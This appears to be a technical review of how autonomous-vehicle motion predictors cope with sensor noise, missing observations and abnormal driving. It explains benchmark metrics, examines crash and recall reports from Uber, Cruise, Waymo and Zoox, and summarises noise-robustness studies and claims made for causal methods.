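# Robustness of motion prediction in autonomous vehicles to sensor noise, missing observations and abnormal driving, and whether causal methods help

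## What a motion predictor receives and how its errors are measured

Motion prediction means forecasting where the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around an autonomous vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Researchers also call it trajectory prediction or motion forecasting, and they usually call the road users "agents". A motion predictor, today almost always a neural network, makes the forecast from a map and each agent's history, a record of past positions covering one to a few seconds. The vehicle's planning software then searches for a manoeuvre that fits the forecast.

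Engineers train and score motion predictors mostly on clean recordings of ordinary traffic. On the road, sensors can mislocate objects or miss those hidden behind a parked van, and some people drive in ways that hardly appear in the recordings. Robustness is how well a predictor copes with these conditions. In *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for a robust predictor. Its output should stay consistent when the history is slightly perturbed, and it should have learned the true relation between past and future instead of patterns peculiar to the training data. Causal methods aim for the second property, and some of their developers expect the first to follow from it.

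### From sensors to a plan

An autonomous vehicle about to turn left at a junction may face an oncoming car that is approaching a crosswalk. The vehicle can turn if the car stops for a pedestrian, but has to wait if the car drives on.

Waymo (2024), a US company that runs driverless taxis, lists lidar, radar, cameras and external microphones as its sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so the oncoming car first appears as a cloud of points. A detector turns points and pixels into a box with a position, a size and a heading. A tenth of a second later, the detector produces a new set of boxes, and a tracker matches them to the previous ones. The matched boxes form a history for each road user, from which the system can estimate speed and position in the lane (*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). In an error called an identity switch, the tracker attaches a plausible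 history to the wrong road user, for example the oncoming car's history to the car behind it.

The predictor takes the tracks and the map and returns several possible paths for the oncoming car, each with a probability, say 0.7 for driving through and 0.3 for stopping. The planner treats these paths as constraints on the vehicle's own route.

Errors in one stage of this chain can carry over into the next. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), modular systems often pass only a few descriptors between stages, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors from accumulating that runs fast enough for a moving vehicle. If the detector puts the box half a metre too far left, a predictor that receives only boxes has no image to correct it from. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes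 that measurement noise can pass into the predictor and make its forecasts unstable.

Some newer systems separate the stages less strictly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both objects and embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that can hold more information than a box. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a single decoder that outputs both predictions for other road users and driving actions. The standard public benchmarks still use tracks as input and paths as output, though, and most of the robustness findings below come from them.

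### The contents of the input

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a good example of such a benchmark. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, built it from drives in six US cities, and it now holds 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each. The developers cut these into windows of 91 samples at ten samples a second: ten for the past, one for the current moment and 80 for the future. The predictor therefore receives 11 samples, or 1.1 seconds of data, and has to forecast the next 8 seconds. (From the oldest of the 11 samples to the newest exactly one second passes, which is why many papers speak of a one-second history.)

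Each sample gives the three-dimensional centre of the road user's box, its length, width and height, its heading and its velocity. It also includes a valid flag, which is 1 if there is a measurement and 0 if there is none, for instance because the road user was out of range or behind something. The arrays described in Waymo's *tf.Example Format* have room for 128 road users and contain −1 in every cell without a measurement. A model that ignored the flag would treat −1 as a coordinate and place the missing road user one metre west and one metre south of the map's origin, which may be far from the junction. Some road users have no valid sample in the past and appear only in the future part of the recording. Waymo's guide to the dataset, *Motion*, says that they are of no use for motion prediction.

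The arrays also hold the histories of neighbouring road users, and 46% of scenes have more than 32 road users. The model receives the map as points half a metre apart along lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges and crosswalks, together with stop signs and the state of the traffic lights. From these inputs it has to predict the motion of up to eight road users per scene. In choosing them, Waymo favoured those that do not move straight ahead at constant speed, because most traffic does, which would make the test too easy.

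Ettinger and colleagues compared how much each input contributes to accuracy. They trained a recurrent neural network to output six paths and measured how far the best of the six lay from the true path, on average over 8 seconds. With only the vehicle's own history, the error was 2.63 m. Adding the neighbours reduced it to 1.67 m, adding the map instead reduced it to 1.54 m, and adding both reduced it to 1.36 m. Adding traffic lights as well reduced it by another 0.02 m. Much of a predictor's accuracy therefore depends on information beyond the road user's own track. This information helps when the track is poor, but it also adds more inputs that can be wrong.

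Ettinger and colleagues produced the dataset's tracks after the drives were recorded, using an offboard system that has more computing power than the software on the car and can use later frames to correct earlier ones. They wanted research to concentrate on behaviour instead of perception noise. On five test drives, the offboard boxes were about as close to the reference boxes as those drawn by independent human annotators, while a detector and tracker of the onboard type had a much larger mean distance error. This matters for every robustness result that uses the dataset, because the ordinary benchmark score measures prediction from more accurate tracks than a car would have in traffic.

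### Error on clean data

The basic quantity is the distance between a predicted position and the true one. Let $s_t$ be the true position at step $t$, and $\hat{s}^{\,k}_t$ the position on the $k$-th of $K$ predicted paths. Over $T$ future steps,

$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_t-s_t\rVert ,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_{k}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_T-s_T\rVert .$$

For the best path, the minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the mean distance, and the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance at the last step. Suppose the oncoming car drives straight through the crosswalk at 10 m/s, and the model predicts two paths. Path A is straight but too fast, while path B has the right speed but curves left. Positions are in metres, first along the lane and then across it.

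| Time | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | (5, 0) | (6, 0) | 1.0 | (5, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 1.0 s | (10, 0) | (12, 0) | 2.0 | (10, 1.6) | 1.6 |
| 1.5 s | (15, 0) | (18, 0) | 3.0 | (15, 3.6) | 3.6 |
| Average | | | 2.0 | | 1.87 |

The minADE is 1.87 m, from path B, and the minFDE is 3.0 m, from path A, so the two measures can come from different paths. Adding a third path, however implausible, could not raise either number. Two minADE values are therefore comparable only if they share the same $K$. They must also share the same time horizon. For pairs of interacting vehicles, for example, a simple model from Ettinger and colleagues had a minADE of 0.65 m at 3 seconds and 4.16 m at 8 seconds. Some highway benchmarks evaluate a single path and use the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight because it squares the distances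 before averaging.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends close enough to the true end point. The distance that counts as close enough varies between benchmarks. Argoverse, another public dataset, allows 2 m. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, both tighter for slow road users. For a car faster than 11 m/s, the limits are 1 m sideways and 2 m lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 3 m and 6 m at 8 seconds. Below 1.4 m/s, they are half as large. Because of the cut-off, a small disturbance can change the miss rate a lot, while a big one may not change it at all. Noise that increases the sideways error of a fast car's 3-second forecast from 0.9 m to 1.1 m turns a hit into a miss, but an increase from 3 m to 9 m has no effect because the forecast was already a miss.

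Unlike these measures, negative log-likelihood takes account of how confident the model was in its best path. It applies to models that output a probability distribution over future positions, and it is $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability density that the model gave to what really happened. Lower values are better. If a model forecasts a position along the lane as a bell curve whose centre is off by 3 m, the negative log-likelihood is about 5.4 when the curve's standard deviation is 1 m. It is about 2.5 when the standard deviation is 3 m, because the model allowed for an error of that size. If the forecast had been exactly right, the narrow curve would have scored better, 0.9 against 2.0. A faulty input can therefore leave the model's paths unchanged but its confidence too high, in which case minADE would not change.

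A more basic limitation of distance errors is that they may not reflect how well the vehicle drives. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a predictor's average displacement error was only weakly related to how well the vehicle drove with it. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that even perfect predictions did not improve planning in existing systems that integrate prediction with planning. If the error grows by 0.2 m after a sensor fault, the forecast has got worse, but the ride may not have become more dangerous. Few of the robustness experiments test whether it did.

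### Error under a fault

To measure robustness, an experimenter runs the predictor twice on the same scenes, once on the original data and once after adding noise, deleting samples or introducing some other fault. The first run gives the clean error and the second the corrupted error. Relative degradation is the rise from one to the other as a share of the clean error:

$$\text{relative degradation}=\frac{\text{corrupted error}-\text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}} .$$

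Both errors are averages over many scenes, so a fault can change individual forecasts without changing the average. Suppose a test has two scenes, each with a clean minADE of 1.0 m. If the fault raises minADE to 1.3 m in the first scene and happens to lower it to 0.7 m in the second, the mean change and the relative degradation are both zero.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, ran into this when they deleted irrelevant road users from Waymo's scenes and found that the error fell in a large fraction of them. They therefore averaged the size of the change and ignored its sign:

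$$\text{per-scene absolute change}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{corrupted error}_i-\text{clean error}_i\bigr| .$$

In the two-scene test this gives 0.3 m. In their data, the average minADE of a predictor named MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, or 5%, while the per-scene absolute change was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the clean error. Papers sometimes report the second kind of percentage as "relative change", and a reader who takes it for the rise in average error will overestimate that rise about sevenfold here.

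A predictor can degrade little and still have a large error. In the same experiment, Wayformer's error rose from 0.393 m to 0.406 m (3.3%), and SceneTransformer's rose from 0.250 m to 0.265 m (6%). Wayformer degraded less, but its error after the deletion was still about 50% larger than SceneTransformer's. Relative degradation is the increase in error divided by the clean error, so the same increase looks smaller for a model that starts out poor. The extreme case is a rule that assumes every road user will keep its current velocity. The rule doesn't use neighbours as input, so its degradation when they are deleted is exactly zero, yet its average error for vehicles on Waymo's standard validation scenes is 11 m at 8 seconds. Any claim of robustness should therefore include the error on corrupted inputs as well as the change.

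### Three kinds of fault

At the crosswalk, three different things can go wrong with what the predictor gets to see.

The measurements may be wrong. For example, the sensors may place an oncoming car 30 cm too far to one side, or the tracker may confuse it with another vehicle (an identity switch). Small errors matter because the history is so short. With samples a tenth of a second apart, a position error of 10 cm changes the speed computed from two neighbouring samples by 1 m/s, and extrapolating at that speed for 8 seconds gives a position that is off by 8 m. Predictors are more accurate than this because they use more than two samples and usually receive a separate velocity estimate, but the calculation shows why small errors in the observed positions can lead to larger errors in the predicted ones.

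Some measurements may be missing. For example, a van may hide the oncoming car for half of the past second, or the car may have just come into range and have only one sample of history. In well-made data, the predictor receives a valid flag that marks these gaps, but the flag doesn't identify measurements that are present but wrong.

In other cases, the measurements are correct but the behaviour is unusual, such as when the oncoming driver runs a red light or swerves across the centre line. This behaviour is hard to predict because the training data contained few examples of it.

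Experimenters have to test these faults in different ways. For wrong or missing measurements, they can take any recorded scene and add random noise to the history or delete some positions. The recorded future is still the right answer, because the car did drive that way. The survey by Hagenus and colleagues calls this testing on perturbed data. It does not work for unusual behaviour, because a driver who had swerved would have had a different future. Researchers must instead search the recordings for rare scenes, which the survey calls slicing, or simulate such driving and accept that real drivers may behave differently. The survey treats deliberate attacks, where an adversary looks for the most harmful small change to the input, as a separate problem from natural disturbances.

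The faults also call for opposite responses. Suppose the last three samples show the oncoming car drifting 30 cm towards the centre line. A good predictor should discount the drift if it is sensor noise, but not if it is the start of a swerve. A method that smooths away every irregularity in the history may score well under added noise and badly on erratic drivers, so success with one kind of fault is weak evidence of success with the others.

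### Causes and correlations at a crosswalk

The case for causal methods starts with the concern that a predictor may learn patterns from its training data that don't hold in new scenes. *Beyond Patterns* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which cars in the training scenes often accelerate through a crosswalk. A conventional model learns this pattern and predicts that a car will also accelerate at the next crosswalk, but the car stops.

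If hardly any pedestrians were present when those training scenes were recorded, the link between a crosswalk ahead and a car speeding up is a spurious correlation, a regularity that helps prediction in the training data but can fail elsewhere. Roelofs and colleagues give a cruder example, a model that uses the number of parked cars in a faraway parking lot.

Such correlations can arise from a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the outcome. Wang and colleagues treat the road layout as a confounder. Drivers slow down as they approach a crosswalk, which appears in the motion history, and they may stop at it, which is the future to be predicted. The crosswalk therefore partly explains why slow approaches and stops go together. A model that has learned to predict a stop from a slow approach will then be wrong about a driver who is moving slowly to look for a parking space.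 The predictor receives the map and could take the layout into account, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will.

An intervention changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was, which helps distinguish causes from things that merely occur together. Causal theory writes it as $do(X=x)$, meaning that someone sets $X$ to the value $x$ instead of observing that it has this value. If removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk makes an oncoming car drive on, the pedestrian is a causal road user for that car. A car in a distant parking lot is non-causal because removing it would not change what the oncoming car does. Nobody can replay real traffic without the pedestrian, so for their dataset Roelofs and colleagues had human annotators judge which road users influenced the driving of Waymo's own vehicle.

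Invariance means that the relation between an input and the outcome stays the same across conditions. For example, drivers brake for a person who steps out in front of them in Boston and in Singapore, at noon and at night. The relation between crosswalks and acceleration is less stable, because it depends on how many people are on foot. A predictor that relies on the first relation should lose less accuracy under a domain shift, such as a move to another city, than one that relies on the second. But it can still fail when measurements are faulty, because it receives information about the cause through sensors. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the cause of the braking is missing from the input.

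In their introduction, Wang and colleagues nevertheless extend this promise to sensor noise, missing data and abnormal driving alike. They argue that causal inference identifies the underlying mechanisms and "can effectively filter out these noises or random perturbations", so that predictions remain stable and accurate. In their experiments, they add noise and delete frames. If the claim holds in general, a predictor should have a lower corrupted error with its causal components than without them, whether measurements are wrong, measurements are missing or drivers really are behaving abnormally.

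## Failures reported from vehicles on public roads

Investigators or the companies themselves have traced some crashes back to what the vehicle's software tracked and predicted. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and publishes much of what the vehicle recorded. Manufacturers have to report safety defects to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a recall report. A recall of driving software usually means an update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

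These documents are good evidence that a fault occurs in traffic and can do harm. They cannot show how often it occurs, because they are written after a collision and leave out trips on which the same fault had no consequences. They also cannot show whether another kind of predictor would have handled the same situation, since that would require running both predictors on the same recording. Recall reports are written by the manufacturer, are often only a few paragraphs long, and give little detail about the predictor's input.

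Many recalls of driving software concern problems other than tracking or prediction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), from Zoox, another US robotaxi company, describes software that could miss heavy smoke. The documents for the cases below do mention tracking or prediction.

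### A wrong label and a lost history

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified her and predicted her path.

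The vehicle had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failure during the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian and repeatedly switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other".

The label mattered because Uber's predictor worked out an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. The class supplied a likely goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the predictor discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

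| Time before impact | Class | History available | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Other | None | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | None | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | About 0.3 s | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or other, alternating | Lost at each change | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | None | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | About 0.1 s | Along the left lane |
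| 1.5 s | Other | None | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | None | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The lost history explains why the predictor so often treated a walking woman as a stationary object. It does not explain the forecasts at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when some history was available but the predictor still predicted that she would move along the lane. The assumed goal was wrong in those forecasts because the design made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so keeping the history might not have been enough to correct the forecast. The failure therefore involved all three kinds of fault: a wrong label, missing history, and behavior the predictor did not allow for.

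The car planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer right around what it had classified as a stationary object. The woman kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the car could no longer steer around her. Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay the company had added because it feared false alarms. By then, braking within the software's limits could not prevent the collision, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s).

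The wrong forecasts led to a death because the safeguards behind them had failed or were off. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber's safety management, including how the company handled the known limits of its classification and prediction. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

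After the crash, Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and added midblock crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

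This simulation is the closest these documents come to comparing two predictors on the same scene, but Uber ran it itself and had changed several components at once. If the new software kept the correct label from 4.5 seconds onwards, the new history rule had no later reclassification to handle. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much that rule contributed.

Tempe is also the only one of these cases that began with a wrong measurement, which was an incorrect label. None of the documents traces a crash to small random errors in position, the easiest kind for experimenters to add to a recorded history. Such errors may still have contributed to some of the crashes, since a short recall report would be unlikely to list them.

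### Hidden and forgotten road users

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of April 3 explains how. The software detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. Once the bus was in the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car began to brake too late.

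The missing measurements contributed less to the collision than the values the software substituted for them. The rear section was directly ahead of the car and slowing down, but the software based its forecast on the assumed motion of a section that the sensors could no longer see. Cruise had introduced the relevant software feature in January and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the collision. It said the scenario would not recur but did not describe what it had changed in the predictor.

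Losing track of a hidden road user can be just as dangerous. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could stop detecting a person lying at certain places right next to the vehicle when it was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. The predictor cannot forecast the path of someone who has dropped out of its input. Zoox updated its software by May 21 and argued that this detection failure was highly unlikely at higher speeds.

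A much worse crash happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were driving side by side towards a crosswalk, where a woman was crossing against the signal. Cruise later gave its California regulator a partly redacted analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses that analysis to reconstruct a timeline. All times here are measured back from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

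The Cruise car began tracking the woman 38.3 seconds before hitting her and correctly forecast that she would clear its lane. At 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two. The planner checked each forecast against the car's own route but did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. She stopped in front of the Nissan, which struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, carried her along and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

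The Cruise car's tracker lost the pedestrian 2.0 seconds before impact and then recognised her only intermittently. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when the car was about 6.5 m from the point of impact. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car issued its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified obstacle. After the impact, it stopped briefly, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

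Two problems preceded this impact. While tracking was still good, the software failed to work out what its own forecasts implied. The tracker then lost a road user who was still there. Better tracking would have helped only with the second problem. Exponent listed the software's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter the lane as a contributing factor, but also estimated that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman argues that the car should have recognised the danger earlier, when she stopped in traffic or when the Nissan hit her.

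Cruise's recall did not address either problem. The *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2, 2023) covers the system that detected the collision and made the car pull over. With the update, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that this defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The estimate doesn't measure how often the tracker loses a pedestrian, which may happen far more often without leading to a crash.

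### Accurate measurements and unexpected motion

In the remaining cases, the companies reported no sensor error. The other vehicle did something that the software had not predicted, or had assigned too low a probability.

In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across the path of an oncoming car, which was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other driver instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

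Cars in a right-turn lane usually turn right, partly because of the lane marking. The relation in the training data is therefore partly causal, but it still fails when a driver ignores the marking. The car's speed was a clue that this might happen. Following a bend with a radius of 15 m at 40 mph takes a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road, so the driver would have had to brake sharply before turning.

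Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) presents the braking as the less dangerous of two options at the time and cites a police report that put most of the blame on the other driver. But it acknowledges that the software may not have correctly predicted the other driver's sudden change of path. Cruise improved its predictions in an update for all 80 vehicles and determined that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The company had recorded one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That figure counts only collisions, so the number of wrong predictions that ended without one is unknown.

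The Waymo recall concerns a pickup that moved in an unusual way because it was being towed. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, while the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone.

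Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the risk to incorrect predictions for towed vehicles that stay at an angle to the towing vehicle and do not follow in its track. Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo does not say where the software expected the pickup to go. A car normally moves roughly in the direction it faces, so a predictor that relies on this rule will misjudge a pickup that is travelling backwards. Even if the heading and velocity are both accurate, the combination can be one that rarely occurs in the training data.

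The second collision makes it unlikely that a brief disturbance caused the first. Cars in a fleet can run the same predictor, so they can all make the same error when they meet the same vehicle. A cleaner or longer history would probably not have helped, because the strange angle persisted. Waymo began installing a fix on December 20 and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12.

A more recent Zoox case involved fairly ordinary driving. On April 8, 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a situation in which a car creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan the robotaxi's route accordingly. When the car stopped instead, the robotaxi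 could not react in time.

An error of this kind may not show up in minADE. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.95 to the car pulling out and 0.05 to it stopping, and the car then follows the predicted stopping path. The minADE is close to zero, but a planner that relies on the more probable path will still choose the wrong route.

Zoox found in simulations that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and kept its driverless cars off faster roads until it had installed an update on all 270 vehicles. Higher speed leaves less room to correct a wrong forecast. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 23 m to stop from 40 mph and about 9 m from 25 mph.

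Braking at every doubtful forecast would risk rear-end collisions. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unnecessarily hard. In one collision, the motorcycle was weaving through traffic behind the vehicle. Zoox reported that the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision", but did not say whether a wrong forecast of the motorcycle's path was the cause. NHTSA eventually counted four collisions in its investigation of Zoox's braking, three of them with injuries.

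## Noise added to recorded trajectories

Crash reports rarely mention small random errors in position, so researchers create such errors themselves. They shift every position in a clean history by a random amount and measure how much the forecast error grows. The most common version uses independent Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde{s}_t=s_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

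Here $s_t$ is the recorded position at step $t$ of the history, $\tilde{s}_t$ is the position the predictor receives, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. Independent means that the error at one step gives no information about the error at the next. (Some causal papers also use the word "noise" for an extra input that depends on the curvature of the path, but that is a planted spurious correlation and not a sensor error.)

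### From position error to speed error

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 m and the samples are 0.1 s apart. Subtracting two successive positions combines two independent errors, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.2=0.28$ m. Dividing by 0.1 s gives a speed error of 2.8 m/s, so a parked car can appear to move faster than a person walks. The error in acceleration is even larger because the calculation uses three positions and divides by the square of the time step. It is $\sqrt{6}\times 0.2/0.1^2\approx 49$ m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity.

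Real recordings contain the same artefact. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) examined NGSIM, a set of US highway recordings that researchers still use as a benchmark, and found a driver who appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. To avoid this artefact, *Beyond Lanes* (2026), a study of filmed traffic, smooths all positions before computing speeds.

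A predictor can avoid most of the amplification by using the whole history. For a car moving at constant velocity, fitting a straight line through all 11 samples of a Waymo history reduces the speed error from the 2.8 m/s obtained with the last two samples to 0.19 m/s. The forecast is then off by about 1.5 m after 8 seconds. Independent noise therefore has a fairly mild effect on a model that averages over the history, though it is severe for one that relies on the last two samples. A network trained on clean histories may not learn to average, because doing so would do little to reduce its training error.

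### A benchmark based on faults in a test vehicle

In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) criticised studies for often giving no reason for their choice of noise level, $\sigma$. If the noise doesn't resemble what happens in a vehicle, the measured loss of accuracy won't match the loss on the road, and a remedy that works in the test may fail there.

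The benchmark tests extreme versions of three faults that the team had met when running predictors in its own vehicle: missing road information, late detection and a badly wrong heading. It deletes the whole map, keeps only the most recent sample of the history, or turns the last observed heading by 90°. Its "noisy heading" is thus a fixed offset, and it includes no random position noise. The heading errors in the vehicle were larger than the team had expected, but the paper does not give their size, so 90° isn't a measured level.

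The team tested four predictors on Waymo data. One assumes constant velocity. Another is an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that here used only the road user's own history. MotionCNN receives the scene as a stack of images, and MultiPath++ receives it as numbers that include speed. The test set contained 54,903 vehicles, 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists. The team then retrained the three learned predictors separately for each fault, using the original data plus a copy with that fault. The table gives minADE in metres, with the error after retraining in brackets.

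| Predictor | Clean | No map | One sample only | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 (9.37) | 23.45 (6.30) |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 (1.59) | 3.96 (1.75) | 18.74 (1.46) |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 (1.81) | 2.49 (2.40) | 20.70 (1.31) |

With the wrong heading, MultiPath++ had a relative degradation of 1,445%, and all three learned predictors did much worse than the constant-velocity rule. The cause is a step before prediction, in which the software moves the scene so that the road user's last position is the origin and rotates it so that its heading points along a fixed axis. A wrong heading makes the software rotate the map, the neighbours and the history together by the wrong angle. This preserves almost all the information, but the car seems to move sideways, which never happened in training.

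This may also explain why retraining worked so well for the heading fault. The offset was always 90°, and the retrained model could detect it from the direction of travel. A random error of 10° or 20° might be harder to distinguish from the start of a turn.

When the history is missing, by contrast, the information is gone, and retraining hardly helped the LSTM or MultiPath++. But it did help MotionCNN, whose performance had dropped most with a single sample because its images contain no speed. It is unclear why the retrained MotionCNN then did better than MultiPath++, which receives the speed directly.

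Retraining changed the error on clean data by less than 5% in most cases, and sometimes reduced it. The exception was MultiPath++ trained with missing maps, whose clean error rose by 16%, from 1.34 to 1.56 m. The benchmark lists a relative degradation of only 16% for this model without a map, because it divides by the higher clean error after retraining. Measured against the original 1.34 m, the degradation is 35%.

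Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also found that many individual forecasts improved when the input got worse, and suspected that the models had not learned the true relations in the data. The improvements are weak evidence for this, since almost any change to the input will move some forecasts closer to the truth by chance. More importantly for practice, they also caution that retraining protects only against the faults engineers have thought of, and that nobody can list every possible fault.

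### Tests of newer predictors

Later studies still choose noise levels in different ways. *NATRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) used 0.2 and 0.4 m for pedestrians because these levels "present a challenge" when a person walks about 1 m in a second. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) added noise with $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.5 to the input features of NGSIM vehicles. Its predictor still recognised lane keeping fairly well, but lost accuracy faster on lane changes, which begin as small sideways movements.

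The effect can also be very small. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) added noise of 0.2 and 0.4 to the inputs of two predictors, and the per-scene absolute change was 0.75% to 2.1%.

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*. They tested five predictors that use transformers, the network design behind most current models, on Argoverse 2, where models forecast 6 seconds of motion from 5 seconds of history. For road users detected by the car's own sensors, they added position noise with a standard deviation of one thousandth of the distance, which is 5 cm at 50 m and at most 14 cm, at 140 m. They applied the same rule to speed in metres per second and heading in radians.

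In this test, other vehicles use radio to report road users that are hidden from the car or too far away for it to detect, so these road users stay in the input. This is called V2X (vehicle-to-everything) communication. The sender reports positions relative to its own, so an error in its own location carries over to everything it reports. The study models this error as additional Gaussian noise of up to 2 m, and later 5 m.

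The following results are for DeMo++, the most robust of the five models. The study computes minADE on the predicted path with the best end point, which differs slightly from the usual definition.

| Noise in the histories | minADE, six paths | minFDE, six paths | Miss rate, six paths | Average error of the most probable path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 12% | 1.50 m |
| Sensing only | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 16% | 1.77 m |
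| Sensing and 0.5 m radio | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 23% | 2.64 m |
| Sensing and 1 m radio | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 28% | 3.54 m |
| Sensing and 2 m radio | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 33% | 4.79 m |

Salehi and colleagues conclude that the predictors are largely robust to sensing noise and fail mainly under radio noise. However, in the first step in the table, sensing noise of a few centimetres raised minADE by 41%, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. Heading error may be partly responsible, because the rule sets it at 0.14 radians (8°) at the largest distance, but the study did not test the three quantities separately.

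They also looked at road users that the car's own sensors had seen for more than 90% of the history. Adding 2 m of radio noise raised minADE for this group by 52%, which they attribute to the few samples received by radio. Sensing noise probably also accounts for a good part of the increase.

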